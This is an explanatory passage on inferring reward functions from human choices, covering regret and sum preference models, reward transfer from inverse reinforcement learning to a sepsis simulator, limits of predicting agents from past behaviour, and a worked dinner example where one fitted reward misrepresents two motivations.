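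To see which model describes people better, the researchers taught participants the rewards in a game about a delivery van and collected 1,812 comparisons from 50 of them. The regret model typically gave the participants' answers a probability of 57% and the sum model 54%, compared with 50% for guessing. With plenty of data, both models led to nearly optimal driving, but the regret model did so more often when data were scarce. So the practical difference was modest in this game. The regret model also has a weakness, since it assumes that people can recognize the best action.

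### Taking values to a new environment

An inferred reward function is most useful where nobody has demonstrated what to do, but its errors can also do new damage there. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) studies a program that learns rewards from an expert in one environment and uses them to plan in another. If the program first estimates the rewards and then treats them as known, its fitting errors carry over directly into the new plan. Solving the equations for both environments together removes the main effect of those errors.

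In a simulator of sepsis treatment with few expert demonstrations, the joint method cut the average squared error in the estimated value of patients' states from 83.4 to 6.7. But treatment decisions barely improved, with the loss from choosing worse treatments falling only from 0.171 to 0.168. Both methods also assume that the expert is noisily rational and use no treatment as the anchor action, and more precise estimates can't correct an error in either assumption.

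An observer who knows what an agent wants may still be unable to predict what it will do in a new environment. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and has learned exactly how well each works for its current patients. Doctors then want to use it for people who also take a drug that changes their blood pressure. Its recommendations will depend on its model of how blood pressure affects the treatments. The table shows the chance of a good outcome under two models of the world the AI might have.

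| | First treatment | Second treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Present patients, either model | 40% | 60% |
| New patients, first model | 20% | 80% |
| New patients, second model | 80% | 40% |

Both models fit everything the doctors have seen, but they lead to opposite recommendations for the new patients. Bellot and colleagues derive the exact conditions under which past behaviour rules out some of an agent's future choices. In this example, past behaviour rules out neither treatment. An observer who also had to infer the agent's goals would have even less information.

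### Fitting one reward to two motivations

Suppose someone is thrifty on half their evenings and indulgent on the other half, and the observer can't see which motivation is active. Each evening they are noisily rational with β = 1. The table shows the reward for each of three dinners under each motivation, and under the single reward function that best fits all the choices together.

| | Lentils | Pasta | Steak |
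|---|---|---|---|
| Thrift | 2 | 0.2 | −2 |
| Indulgence | −2 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Single fitted reward | 0 | 0.08 | 0 |

If each menu offers only two dinners, this person chooses lentils over steak 50% of the time, pasta over lentils 52% of the time, and pasta over steak 52% of the time. The single reward function predicts all three figures exactly, so more choices from two-dinner menus would only confirm it.

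Now a meal service offers two plans. One delivers pasta every evening, and the other lets the customer pick lentils or steak each evening. An adviser who relies on the single reward function and treats the variation in choices as error will recommend the pasta, which is worth 0.08 an evening under that function, compared with 0 for lentils or steak. But the customer would pick lentils when thrifty and steak when indulgent, with occasional slips, so the second plan is actually worth 1.93 an evening and the pasta only 0.2. The second plan is better on both kinds of evening, so it is the better choice however we weigh thrift against indulgence.

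The adviser has treated a change of motivation as an error. An economist who interpreted the variation as a response to unseen circumstances would recommend the right plan here, because being free to respond to circumstances has value. But this economist would still go wrong if the customer lost their job and became thrifty every evening. The single reward function would still predict that the customer chooses lentils over steak half the time, when they would actually do so 98% of the time, and would still rank pasta first.

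Observing two choices on the same evening would reveal the problem, provided the person's motivation doesn't change between them. Someone who has just chosen lentils over steak is probably feeling thrifty and would choose lentils over pasta 84% of the time, but the single reward function predicts 48%.
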